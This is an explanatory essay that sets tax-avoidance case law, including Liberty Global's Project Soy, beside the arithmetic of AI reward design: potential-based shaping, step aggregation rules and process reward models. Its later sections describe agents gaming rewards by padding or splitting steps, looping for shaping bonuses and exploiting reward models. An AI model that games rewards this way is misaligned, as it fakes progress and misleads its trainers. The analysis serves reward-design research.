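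The second condition makes the British rule narrower than the American end-result test, which lets a court join two steps even when both have good business reasons, as the sale and the merger in *King Enterprises* did. But in *Furniss* the judges went further than American courts usually do. Wood Bastow paid Greenjacket, not the Dawsons, and the judges still taxed the Dawsons as though they had sold for cash.

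### How certain the next step must be

The Dawsons had an agreed buyer when they brought in Greenjacket. Four years after deciding their case, the House of Lords considered in *Craven v White* (1988) what happens when a taxpayer makes the tax-saving move before agreeing a sale. The White family had restarted talks with one possible buyer for their company, but had no agreement, when they exchanged their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company. After more negotiation, that buyer purchased the business from the Isle of Man company.

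By three votes to two, the judges refused to treat the exchange and the sale as one transaction. Lord Oliver would have combined them only if, when the taxpayers took the intermediate step, the series was already planned to produce a particular result and there was no practical likelihood that the rest would not happen. The step also had to have no purpose except tax, and the planned events had to have taken place. When the Whites exchanged their shares, nobody could predict with any certainty whether they would sell, who would end up with the business, or on what terms.

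A second appeal, *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Bowater Property Developments*, concerned land that Bowater was negotiating to sell. A tax on development gains exempted the first part of each company's gain, so Bowater divided the land among five companies in its group, each of which could claim its own exemption. The buyer withdrew, but later came back and bought the land from all five. The judges allowed five exemptions on this one sale because the talks had broken down between the division of the land and the sale.

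The rule falls between the binding-commitment and end-result tests in American law, requiring more than intention but not a contract. It lets taxpayers know where they stand on the day they take a step, because the judge looks at what was practically certain then, not at what happened later. But it favours people who plan early. Someone who sets up an offshore company before looking for a buyer keeps the tax benefit, but would lose it by doing the same thing a week after shaking hands on a sale. Lord Templeman and Lord Goff dissented, understandably, since neither the Whites' exchange nor Bowater's division of the land had any purpose besides tax.

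### Reading the statute against the facts

Lord Scarman warned in *Furniss* that this area of law was at an early stage and would "develop from case to case". Later judges stopped treating Lord Brightman's conditions as a separate rule about tax avoidance and instead asked what the particular statute was meant to cover.

In *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v McGuckian* (1997), the trustee of a shareholding sold its right to a dividend to another company just before the dividend was due, hoping that the money it received would count as capital instead of income. The House of Lords ignored the sale and taxed the dividend, according to the Irish Times law report *Non-commercial step inserted into pre-ordained series of transactions disregarded for tax purposes*. Lord Steyn blamed the growth of avoidance schemes partly on the "formalistic insistence on examining steps in a composite scheme separately".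 Lord Browne-Wilkinson applied Lord Brightman's conditions but described the approach as a way of interpreting tax legislation.

If interpretation decides the matter, the same kind of step can count under one statute and not under another. In the Westmoreland case of 2001 (excerpted by Tax Management India, a tax information site), Lord Nicholls said that the outcome depends on the particular facts and the particular statute. A property company had borrowed from its shareholders' pension scheme to pay the interest it owed to that same scheme. The money went in a circle, much as in Ramsay's scheme, but the statute gave relief for interest "paid", and the judges held that the company had paid it.

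The 2009 High Court case *Mayes v HM Revenue & Customs* had the same outcome. The scheme put money into life insurance bonds and soon withdrew it, which created a tax relief for a later owner of the bonds. Counsel for the tax authority argued that these steps were "programmed to happen" and had no commercial effect. The taxpayer won in the High Court and on appeal, essentially because the rules for such bonds calculated gains by formula, regardless of whether a payment made commercial sense.

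The UK Supreme Court, which had by then replaced the House of Lords, brought these ideas together in *UBS AG v HMRC* (2016). UBS wanted to pay its bankers bonuses free of income tax. It put the money into an offshore company and gave the bankers shares in that company. A statute exempted employees from tax on receiving shares that carried certain restrictions, so UBS added one. If the London stock market rose past a set level during a period of about three weeks, the bankers would have to sell their shares at a discount. This was unlikely to happen, and the condition had nothing to do with the bank's business.

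Lord Reed asked whether the statute, read in the light of its purpose, applied to the facts "viewed realistically". He concluded that Parliament had meant the exemption for restrictions with a genuine business purpose, so he disregarded this one. The tax authority argued that the bankers had in substance received cash. The court disagreed because the shares could be worth more or less than the original bonus, and it taxed the bankers on the shares' value.

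So the statute determined which part of the arrangement the court kept and which it ignored. This approach is more principled than a general power to delete steps, and it explains results like Westmoreland that otherwise look inconsistent. It also gives taxpayers less guidance. Under Lord Brightman's conditions, a planner knew which facts would matter in any case, while the modern approach requires a view about the purpose of each provision.

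### Project Soy

Section 7701(o) of the US tax code codifies the economic substance doctrine. A transaction has economic substance only if, apart from federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. The test applies to any transaction to which the doctrine is "relevant", a word the statute does not define. The statute's only guidance on what counts as one transaction is that the term includes "a series of transactions".

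Liberty Global tested this text with a plan it called Project Soy, which relied on a gap in the 2017 tax reform. Since that reform, American companies have paid tax each year on most of their foreign subsidiaries' earnings, under rules for "global intangible low-taxed income" (GILTI). They can also deduct certain dividends from foreign companies under section 245A. Congress meant this deduction for earnings that the GILTI rules exempt. But GILTI applied only to an American company that still owned the subsidiary on the last day of the subsidiary's tax year. If the owner sold before then, that year's earnings escaped GILTI and could still support the deduction.

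This was useful to a seller because another rule treats a company's gain on the sale of a foreign subsidiary as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings. Liberty Global had a large gain on its 56.6% stake in a Belgian company, Telenet Group Holding, which owned an operating business called Telenet Group. Liberty Global created untaxed earnings in the holding company so that it could turn the whole gain into a deductible dividend.

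| Step | What the companies did | Effect for US tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telenet Group wrote down the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion under Belgian law, so that it owed its holding company money | None yet, because US tax law treated the two as a single company |
| 2 | The holding company bought a financing company, which had lent money to Telenet Group, from Telenet Group for $4 | None yet, for the same reason |
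| 3 | Telenet Group replaced some of its common stock with debt and preferred stock, and changed its legal form | Telenet Group became a separate company, the debts came into being for tax purposes, and the holding company had billions of dollars of earnings |
| 4 | A UK subsidiary of Liberty Global sold the stake in the holding company to Liberty Global's own parent for a $3.2 billion note | A gain of $2.4 billion, which the new earnings turned into a deductible dividend |

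The steps took place within four days in late December 2018. According to the trial court, steps 1 to 3 created $4.8 billion in earnings. Liberty Global's 56.6% share is about $2.7 billion, enough to cover the gain.

The company knew that the Treasury might close the gap with a retroactive regulation, and in 2019 the Treasury did. Liberty Global at first complied, reporting almost $2 billion of the earnings as GILTI, paying the tax and claiming a deduction of about $360 million. Two months later it filed an amended return that treated the regulation as invalid, reported no GILTI and claimed the full $2.4 billion deduction. It then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial judge agreed that the regulation was invalid because the Treasury had issued it without public notice and comment. However, he found for the government under the economic substance doctrine.

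The appeals court also decided the case on economic substance. The government had argued the step-transaction doctrine as an alternative, but neither the trial court nor the appeals court ruled on it.

### The majority and the dissent

On April 21, 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado and nearby states, ruled 2–1 for the government in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). The company had admitted that steps 1 to 3 did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax, so it could win only if the economic substance doctrine was not "relevant" to what it had done. It argued, among other things, that the steps were ordinary ones that Congress had meant to leave alone, such as forming a company, choosing how the tax system classifies it and choosing between debt and stock.

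Judge Murphy, writing for the majority, replied that the transaction to judge was the whole of Project Soy. He relied on the statute's reference to a series of transactions and on how closely the company had tied the steps together. Liberty Global had admitted that it was unlikely to have taken the first three steps "except in contemplation of" the fourth. Murphy's reasoning is close to the interdependence test from the step-transaction cases, although he did not call it that. The committee report behind the 2010 statute listed some basic business transactions to which the economic substance doctrine would not apply, but Murphy thought Project Soy as a whole was not one of them, even if some of its parts were.

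His best argument was that if a protected step kept its protection wherever it appeared, advisers would add one to every scheme or build schemes entirely from such steps, and the doctrine would apply only to people with bad advice. Almost any complicated plan can be divided into steps that look ordinary by themselves, so a court that examines each step separately will rarely find anything wrong.

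Judge Eid, dissenting, thought the majority had failed to ask whether the doctrine was relevant. Congress had made it apply where it is "relevant", and she thought the word must exclude something. She read the older cases as applying the doctrine only where a provision's own terms turn on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. A deduction for a "loss" requires a real loss, and one for "interest" requires a real debt. Other provisions, such as the rules that let a business elect its tax classification, deliberately let taxpayers choose a form purely for tax reasons. She therefore went through Project Soy one step at a time, asking what each provision required.

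Eid relied heavily on *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner*, a 2017 decision by a different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit. A family business had paid commissions to a type of export company that Congress had created as a tax incentive and that need not do any real work. The money then passed to the family's Roth IRAs, retirement accounts with normally tax-free growth but strict contribution limits. The tax authority reclassified the payments as dividends to the shareholders, followed by excessive contributions to the Roth IRAs. The Sixth Circuit rejected this and called such export companies "all form and no substance" by design.

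Murphy took *Summa Holdings* to mean that Congress can explicitly reward transactions with no substance, as it had done for the export companies, and he saw no sign that it had meant to reward Project Soy. Eid read the case to mean that a court may not condemn several lawful steps because together they lead to a result Congress did not foresee. She pointed out that the Sixth Circuit had accepted that Congress might never have meant these accounts to own the export companies, and had held that this made no difference. Her reading is closer to the opinion on this point, since the combination in *Summa Holdings* may have been as unintended as Liberty Global's.

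She also warned that a test based on what Congress intended gives the government a "blank check" to attack any transaction it dislikes. This is a real danger, because the purposes of a long tax statute are often obscure and sometimes conflict. But in this case the trial court had explained how the deduction and the GILTI rules were meant to fit together, and Liberty Global did not dispute this on appeal.

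Eid's sharpest point was about the earnings, which the government called artificial but would have taxed as GILTI if the sale had taken place at the end of the year. She asked, in effect, how they could be artificial on December 28 and real on December 31. Murphy did not answer directly, but her account of the plan suggests an answer. The earnings in step 3 and the gain in step 4 both reflected the value of the same Belgian business. If Liberty Global had waited until the end of the year to sell, the government would have taxed that value in step 3, and the deduction in step 4 would have been a fair way to avoid taxing it again. Under Project Soy, the company paid tax on that value in neither step. Each step can look reasonable because the other seems to deal with the tax, and only someone who looks at both together will notice that neither does.

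Eid conceded in a footnote that it might make sense to look at the whole project if the test is whether the outcome agrees with what Congress intended. Her own test was what each provision requires, and under that test a court should take each step individually. The disagreement about whether to judge the whole project or each step was therefore largely a disagreement about which test to apply. Similarly, a grader of AI agents can go through the record action by action to check whether every action was permitted, but it has to look at the whole attempt to check whether the agent achieved what its designers wanted.

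The majority was less consistent about the unit than its opinion suggests. It treated the whole project as the transaction when it decided that the doctrine was relevant. But it affirmed the result of a trial court that had applied the statutory test to steps 1 to 3, disregarded those steps and kept step 4, which left a sale with a $2.4 billion gain and no deduction. Liberty Global objected that the doctrine must apply to all of the steps or none. If a court disregarded the entire project, the sale and its gain would disappear too. The majority held that the company had raised this argument too late and did not decide it.

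Under Lord Brightman's second condition, a British court removes only the steps that have no business purpose. Section 7701(o) has no equivalent instruction. Keeping the sale in Liberty Global was odd, because the buyer was the seller's own ultimate parent and paid with a note. But the company's admissions covered only the first three steps, and nobody disputed that the gain was real.

### After the ruling

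Commentators disagreed more about whether the decision was welcome than about what it did. Federal Tax Procedure's blog post *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) called the project's steps "farcical" and said the majority was correct. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) told clients that they may no longer be able to defend an integrated plan by showing that courts often respect the kinds of steps it contains. It also noted that there is no clear test for when the doctrine is relevant. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) concluded that taxpayers must define the scope of a transaction carefully.

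Liberty Global asked for a rehearing in June 2026. Groups representing large taxpayers supported the request, as Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports, and they too argued that the ruling gave the tax authority a blank check over routine transactions. The Tenth Circuit refused on August 17. Judges Hartz, Tymkovich and Eid had voted for the full court to hear the case, and Eid wrote a second dissent.

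In it she relied on a new US Tax Court decision. Jones (2025), in *Patel v. Commissioner*, wrote for 18 judges in a case about a Texas eye surgeon who had set up his own insurance companies. Over four years his businesses paid them just over $4.5 million in premiums and deducted the payments. During the same years he bought commercial insurance against many of the same risks for about $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Jones held that section 7701(o) requires a separate decision about relevance, before and apart from the two-part test. In a footnote she disagreed with the trial court in the Liberty Global case, which had held that there was no separate step.

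The tension with the appeals court is smaller than it first appears. The appeals court did not adopt the trial judge's view. It called the issue a "red herring" because the trial judge had in any case found that Liberty Global was seeking a benefit Congress did not intend, and it treated that as enough for relevance. Jones instead looked at the kinds of transaction to which courts had applied the doctrine before. She found that these included insurance, and the surgeon lost. This supports Eid's claim that relevance is a separate question, but not her whole answer to it, because Jones did not start by asking whether the wording of each provision referred to economic reality.

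The approach that applies can now depend on where a taxpayer lives. The Tax Court normally follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal, so it should apply the Liberty Global ruling to cases from Colorado and its own reasoning in *Patel* where no appeals court has ruled otherwise. Such disagreements sometimes lead the Supreme Court to take a case. A losing party has 90 days after being refused a rehearing to petition the Court, and a justice can extend the deadline by up to 60 days. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that Liberty Global had filed a petition.

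## When splitting or padding pays: the arithmetic of step rewards

Judges Murphy and Eid had to decide, after the event, whether to look at Project Soy step by step or as a whole. The designer of an AI agent's reward can work out part of the answer beforehand, because the scoring rule determines whether the number of steps matters. Under some rules, an agent can raise its total reward by splitting the same work into more steps (a splitting exploit) or by adding steps that do no useful work (padding). Under others, it can do so by combining several steps into one.

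### The condition for splitting

Suppose that a piece of work of size x earns a reward of f(x), and that the rewards for separate pieces add up. An agent with two pieces to do, of sizes x and y, can do them separately for f(x) + f(y) or together for f(x + y). Splitting pays when

f(x) + f(y) > f(x + y),

and merging pays when the sign points the other way. A taxpayer wants a low number instead of a high one, so for tax the two cases swap. In the Bowater appeal, each company could exempt the first part of its gain. If the exemption is e and the tax rate is t, one company with a gain of G owes t(G − e). Five companies that share the same gain owe t(G − 5e), as long as each share is larger than e. Dividing the land among five companies therefore saved 4te.

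A fixed bonus for each step works in a similar way. A designer who wants a coding agent to get used to its tools might give it 0.05 for every command that runs without an error, on top of 1 for finishing the task. Reading a 200-line file with one command then earns 0.05, while reading it one line at a time earns 10, ten times the reward for finishing. The reward for a step is f(x) = b + cx, where b is the bonus and c is the rate for real work, so doing a job in n steps instead of one adds (n − 1)b.

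Padding is splitting where one piece is empty, so y = 0. The condition then reduces to f(0) > 0, which means padding increases the total reward whenever a step that achieves nothing still earns something. If finishing the task stops the bonuses, the agent also has a reason to delay finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, makes this point about repeated bonuses and adds that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids the build-up but can still change which route the agent prefers.

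A penalty for each step is the same formula with b below zero, which gives the agent a reason to merge steps. The agent may chain ten commands into one, or give up early if it expects the penalties for continuing to exceed the reward.

A rule favours neither splitting nor merging only if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y, where f(x) is the reward for a piece of work of size x. Setting y equal to x gives f(2x) = 2f(x), and adding more pieces of size x gives f(nx) = n f(x) for any whole number n. So if a piece of size 1 earns c, a piece of size 3 earns 3c and a piece of size one half earns c/2, and the same reasoning covers every fraction. If small changes in the work never make the reward jump, the values in between must follow the same pattern, so f(x) = cx. Other solutions exist, but they are too erratic to use as rewards, so in practice only a reward proportional to the work is neutral.

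This is reassuring only if x measures the work the designer cares about. The K/N reward that Together AI rejected gives an agent nothing extra for regrouping its work, but the agent could still raise K by cheating on the tests.

### Thresholds and cash deposits

Many rules apply only above a certain size, which gives people who want to avoid them a reason to split a transaction into smaller ones. For example, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A single deposit of $18,000 produces one report, while two deposits of $9,000, taken separately, produce none.

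The regulation deals with the simplest version of this by adding deposits together. Under the eCFR's *Aggregation* section, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000, in or out, in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's domestic branches count together. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day.

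The bank needs to know who the money belongs to and when it arrived, but not why the customer divided it. That makes the rule easy to apply, but a customer can avoid it by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which dates from 1986, covers this case by making it a crime to structure a transaction, or to try to, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is breaking another law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

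The statute can cover deposits made on different days, but whether it applies depends entirely on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 of takings every evening commits no offence, but someone who splits $18,000 into two equal deposits to avoid a report does, even if the money was earned legally. Gregory's motive, by contrast, did not decide her case.

A reward designer can copy the first rule fairly easily, by adding up an agent's actions over some period before applying a threshold. The second is much harder, because a trainer would have to establish why the agent divided its work. Moving the threshold doesn't remove the incentive to split. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds to reduce the burden on community banks. Banks would file fewer reports, but a customer slightly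 over the new limit would have the same reason to split.

A threshold that triggers a reward instead of a burden can encourage both splitting and merging. Suppose a designer gives one point for every code change of at least 50 lines. A 100-line change earns one point whole and two points when cut in half. Two 30-line changes earn nothing separately but one point when merged. The agent earns the most by making every change exactly 50 lines long, even when the work calls for a different size.

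### Combining scores for quality

The rewards so far depended on how much work a step did. Often a grader, either a person or another AI model, instead scores how good each step is, say from 0 to 1. An aggregation rule then combines the scores into one number, usually their sum, mean, minimum or product.

Suppose an attempt has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the last contains a serious mistake. The agent could pad the attempt with four trivial steps, such as restating the question, which a grader would have to score 1.0 because nothing is wrong with them. Or it could merge the last two steps. The last column of the table assumes that the grader gives the merged step the average of their scores, 0.55.

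| Aggregation rule | Original four steps | With four trivial steps added | With the bad step merged into a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 6.9 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.8625 | 0.783 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.446 |

Padding more than doubles the sum, which can grow without limit. The mean cannot exceed 1, but any added step that scores above the current mean raises it. Eighteen trivial steps would raise the attempt's mean to 0.95 with the mistake still in it. The agent can also raise the mean without adding new material. If it cuts each of its three good steps in half, and each half still scores 0.9, the mean rises from 0.725 to 0.8.

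Padding cannot raise the minimum or the product, because an extra step can't raise the lowest score and multiplies the product by at most 1. This is roughly what a designer wants for an attempt that is only as good as its worst step, such as a mathematical proof. But the minimum depends only on the worst step, so four steps that all score 0.2 get the same result as the attempt in the table.

The product has a different fault, because every step that scores below 1 lowers it, even a good one. Ten steps that score 0.95 each have a product of about 0.60. If the agent splits the same work into 20 steps that also score 0.95, the product falls to about 0.36. An agent scored this way does better by showing less of its working, which makes the work harder to check.

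Merging exploits the same fault more directly. In the table it triples the product, and nothing in the work has changed. How much an agent gains depends on how the grader scores the merged step:

- If the grader gives it the average, 0.55, the product rises to 0.446.
- If the grader gives it the worse of the two scores, 0.2, the product rises slightly, to 0.162.
- If the grader multiplies the two scores and gives it 0.18, the product does not change.

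The last case is the neutral one. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps were, then the product is the probability that the whole attempt is correct. A consistent grader would reach the same figure however the agent divided the work. But nothing in particular makes graders that consistent, and a mistake is probably easier to miss in a long step than in a short one.

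The rule for combining step rewards determines how an agent can cheat. The sum and the mean reward extra steps, and language models have learned to exploit this in training. The minimum and the product remove that incentive, but they leave the agent a reason to merge steps unless someone else decides where each step ends. Treating every tool call as one step helps a little, although an agent can put several commands into one call.

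Murphy's worry about tax advisers fits a fifth rule, the maximum, under which a scheme gets the score of its best step.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

An agent can pad by repeating steps as well as by adding new ones. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first the agent would very rarely have reached the goal, so they also rewarded progress toward it. Adding such rewards to help an agent learn is called reward shaping.

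In Randløv and Alstrøm's first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, and Randløv and Alstrøm recognized that their reward had encouraged this.

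A rider circling at radius r, with the goal outside the circle, is 2r closer to the goal at the nearest point than at the farthest, so each lap includes 2r of approach and 2r of retreat. If the reward had been proportional to the ground gained, with no penalty for ground lost, a circle with a radius of 20 to 50 meters would have earned 40 to 100 meters' worth of progress on every lap, even though the bicycle ended each lap where it began. The boat in Coast Runners earned its points in much the same way.

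In another example, from Brown University (2024) lecture slides, a robot footballer receives a reward for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for a goal.

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every move costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Adding 3 for each move toward the goal makes a forward move worth 2, while a backward move still costs 1. A move forward and a move back together earn 1 and return the agent to where it started. The agent can repeat this as often as it likes before going to the goal, and each round trip adds 1 to its total.

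If future rewards are discounted, the total reward from this kind of loop is limited, but it can still be large. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates it for an agent that moves between cells on a grid. The agent could shuttle between two neighbouring cells, taking six actions per round trip because it has to turn round twice. If a designer rewarded every move toward the goal and ignored every move away, each round trip would yield about 0.118. With a discount of 1% per action, repeating the trip forever would be worth about 2.0, while the progress rewards for going all the way from the start to the goal total only about 1.

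### Potential-based shaping

The obvious repair is to charge for retreat as much as the agent earns for approach. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed exactly what form the charge should take. The designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), known as its potential, which estimates how promising that state is. For a bicycle it might be the distance to the goal with a minus sign, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. The agent's extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

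F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It is unrelated to the γ that stood for a tax plan in the formula by Fratrič and colleagues. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. When γ is 1, there is no discounting, and F is the change in potential.

Klassen gives his four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still earns 2, because the change in potential adds 3 to the move's reward of −1. A backward move now earns −4. One move forward and one back therefore earn −2 in total, the same as without shaping.

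The same cancellation happens along any path. Over three steps from state s₀ to state s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. This is a telescoping sum, in which each term removes part of the one before. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the general case for an attempt of N steps:

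total with shaping = total without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, the middle term disappears, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. It shifts the total for every course of action from that state by the same amount, so the best course of action does not change.

Ng and colleagues proved this for an agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Klassen sets out their proof, which looks at single actions instead of whole attempts. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. This equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, changes the immediate reward to R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaped reward,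 and reduces the value of the next state by Φ(s′). The result is the same equation for the shaped problem, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a given state, so the ranking of the actions does not change. The identity holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

Without discounting, potential-based shaping also gives an agent the same total reward whether or not it splits a move. An agent that goes from s to s′ by way of m earns Φ(m) − Φ(s) and then Φ(s′) − Φ(m), which add up to Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the reward for the direct move. A step that leaves the potential unchanged earns nothing. Potential-based shaping is the proportional rule with work measured by the change in potential and negative amounts allowed.

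*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, corrects the common overstatement that a loop earns no shaping reward. Individual steps in a loop can earn positive amounts, and with discounting the whole loop can too. In the grid example, a six-action round trip can earn up to about 0.06. But looping forever gives an agent no advantage over going to the goal, because the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀) either way.

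A shaping reward can be useful without being potential-based. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, only the potential-based form guarantees that the best policy stays the best when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Any other bonus will mislead the agent in some environment, but it may be harmless in the one the designer has.

### Conditions on the end and on the score

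The requirement that the final state has a potential of zero is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the second. With shaping and a discount factor of γ, entering the first ending earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the wrong one whenever γ is more than 10/99, or about 0.1. In practice, γ is nearly always much higher.

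Setting the potential to zero at the end fixes this problem. An agent that has moved through increasingly promising states has collected positive shaping rewards, and the last step cancels them. The potential must also be zero when a trainer stops an attempt because time has run out, since the state where it stops is final for that attempt, even if another attempt passed through it.

Designers of language models sometimes keep the last term on purpose. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) defines the state as the question together with everything the model has written so far, and the potential as a grader's score for that text. The step rewards add up to the score of the finished response, so the trainers never need to score the sentences in between, which saves a lot of work. But because the leftover score depends on what the model wrote, by Grześ's formula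 it can change which response earns the most reward. A trainer who keeps it therefore has to make sure it cannot outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the best policy stays the same whether or not the potential's scores are correct. The scores must be consistent, though, because each intermediate state appears twice in the sum, once as the end of a step and once as the beginning of the next. If a grader scores the same state separately each time and gives two different numbers, the difference stays in the total, and an agent may learn to collect it.

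A designer may also improve the potential during training, provided that each state gets its score from the same version at the end of one step and the beginning of the next. Bahrpeyma points out that this can go wrong when a trainer reuses old attempts. If the trainer recomputes the score for the end of a step with a newer potential but keeps the old score for its beginning, the terms no longer cancel.

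Practical systems often meet these conditions only approximately. *TACO* (2026) trains tool-using agents by rewarding the change in estimated outcome reward between two states. The paper includes the telescoping proof as an argument for the form of the reward, but claims no guarantee for the whole system. The estimate only approximates the value of a state, and the training method applies the reward to groups of whole attempts instead of single steps.

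### What shaping leaves alone

A guarantee about the best policy gives a trainer little information about how quickly an agent will find it, or whether it will. According to slides from Brown University, a poor potential can slow learning and make the agent waste effort on bad options, though it cannot change which policy is best. Good potentials estimate how well the agent can still do from each state. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for each attempted move, and each attempt succeeds only 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward for the moves still to come.

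*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes a grid on which shaping rewards can hurt learning. The potential runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and falling into lava ends the attempt. Since every ending must have a potential of zero, an agent halfway to the goal that steps into the lava goes from −0.5 to 0 and immediately earns 0.5, while a step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. Over the whole attempt, falling into the lava and reaching the goal earn the same shaping reward, so only the task reward differs. The best policy still avoids the lava, but early in training the agent gets a much larger immediate reward for falling in than for moving towards the goal.

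Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives potential-based rewards learns in the same way as one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its initial estimates of each state's value. The proof covers agents that keep a table of values and does not automatically extend to large neural networks. Still, it explains why this kind of shaping is safe and why its benefits are limited. Shaping gives the agent a head start, but the original reward still determines what the agent ends up learning to do.

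If the original reward is wrong, shaping preserves the mistake. In the earlier example of the date-counting program, typing in the answers earned 4 points, while an honest attempt with a bug earned 2. Potential-based bonuses would move both totals by the same amount, leaving the gap unchanged. They would not have stopped the boat from circling either, because it earned its points from the game's own score. If that score was the base reward, circling was the best policy, and good shaping would only have helped the agent discover it sooner.

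### A tax on changes in wealth

Ramsay's scheme had the same structure as the bicycle's lap, a gain matched by a loss. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent had its gains counted and its losses ignored, whereas Ramsay wanted its loss counted and its gain ignored to reduce its tax bill. Lord Wilberforce considered the gain and the loss together.

A tax system could get the same result without a judge if it taxed every rise in a person's wealth each year at one flat rate and refunded tax at the same rate for every fall. The yearly amounts would telescope, so the total tax over any period would be the rate times the net change in wealth. Gregory would have saved no tax by putting her shares through the Averill Corporation, or through ten companies. Fratrič and colleagues' test would find no loopholes, because every route between the same two positions would incur the same tax.

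Timing would still matter a little. A taxpayer who claimed a loss this year and reported the matching gain ten years later could use the tax saved in the meantime, which was much of the appeal of the Dawsons' scheme. The discount factor in Ng and colleagues' formula prevents the equivalent problem for agents. Without it, an agent that discounts future rewards could move to a better state, collect the full increase, and move back a step later for a penalty that counts slightly less. Tax law would need to charge interest on postponed tax to have the same effect.

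The larger difficulty is valuation. A tax on yearly changes in wealth needs a reliable value for every asset, even a family company that nobody has offered to buy, whereas a sale provides a price. Potential-based shaping similarly requires the designer to value half-finished work, which for a long task may be nearly as hard as judging the finished result.

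## What happened when models were paid by the step

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study in which people judged every step of a language model's solutions to maths problems. Researchers use such judgments to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. PRMs worked well for choosing among finished answers. A language model wrote many solutions to one problem, the PRM scored every step, and the researchers typically kept the solution whose worst step scored highest. Using PRMs to train a model proved harder. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with rewards for correct final answers, and listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes two general obstacles. Step scores take more resources to produce than a check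 of the final answer, and a model in training can learn to exploit the PRM.

### Adding up the scores

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the usual method of credit assignment was at fault. Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the final result. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

They trained a PRM on the human judgments from Lightman's study, then used it to train three small open models on about 8,000 maths problems, with eight attempts at each. When credit was summed across steps, training collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, one model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

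One attempt from the training shows why. The model was rotating a complex number and wrote three planning steps, then six solving steps. The PRM gave negative scores to the steps that contained mistakes.

| Step | PRM score | Credit when scores are summed | Credit under the minimum-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
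| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

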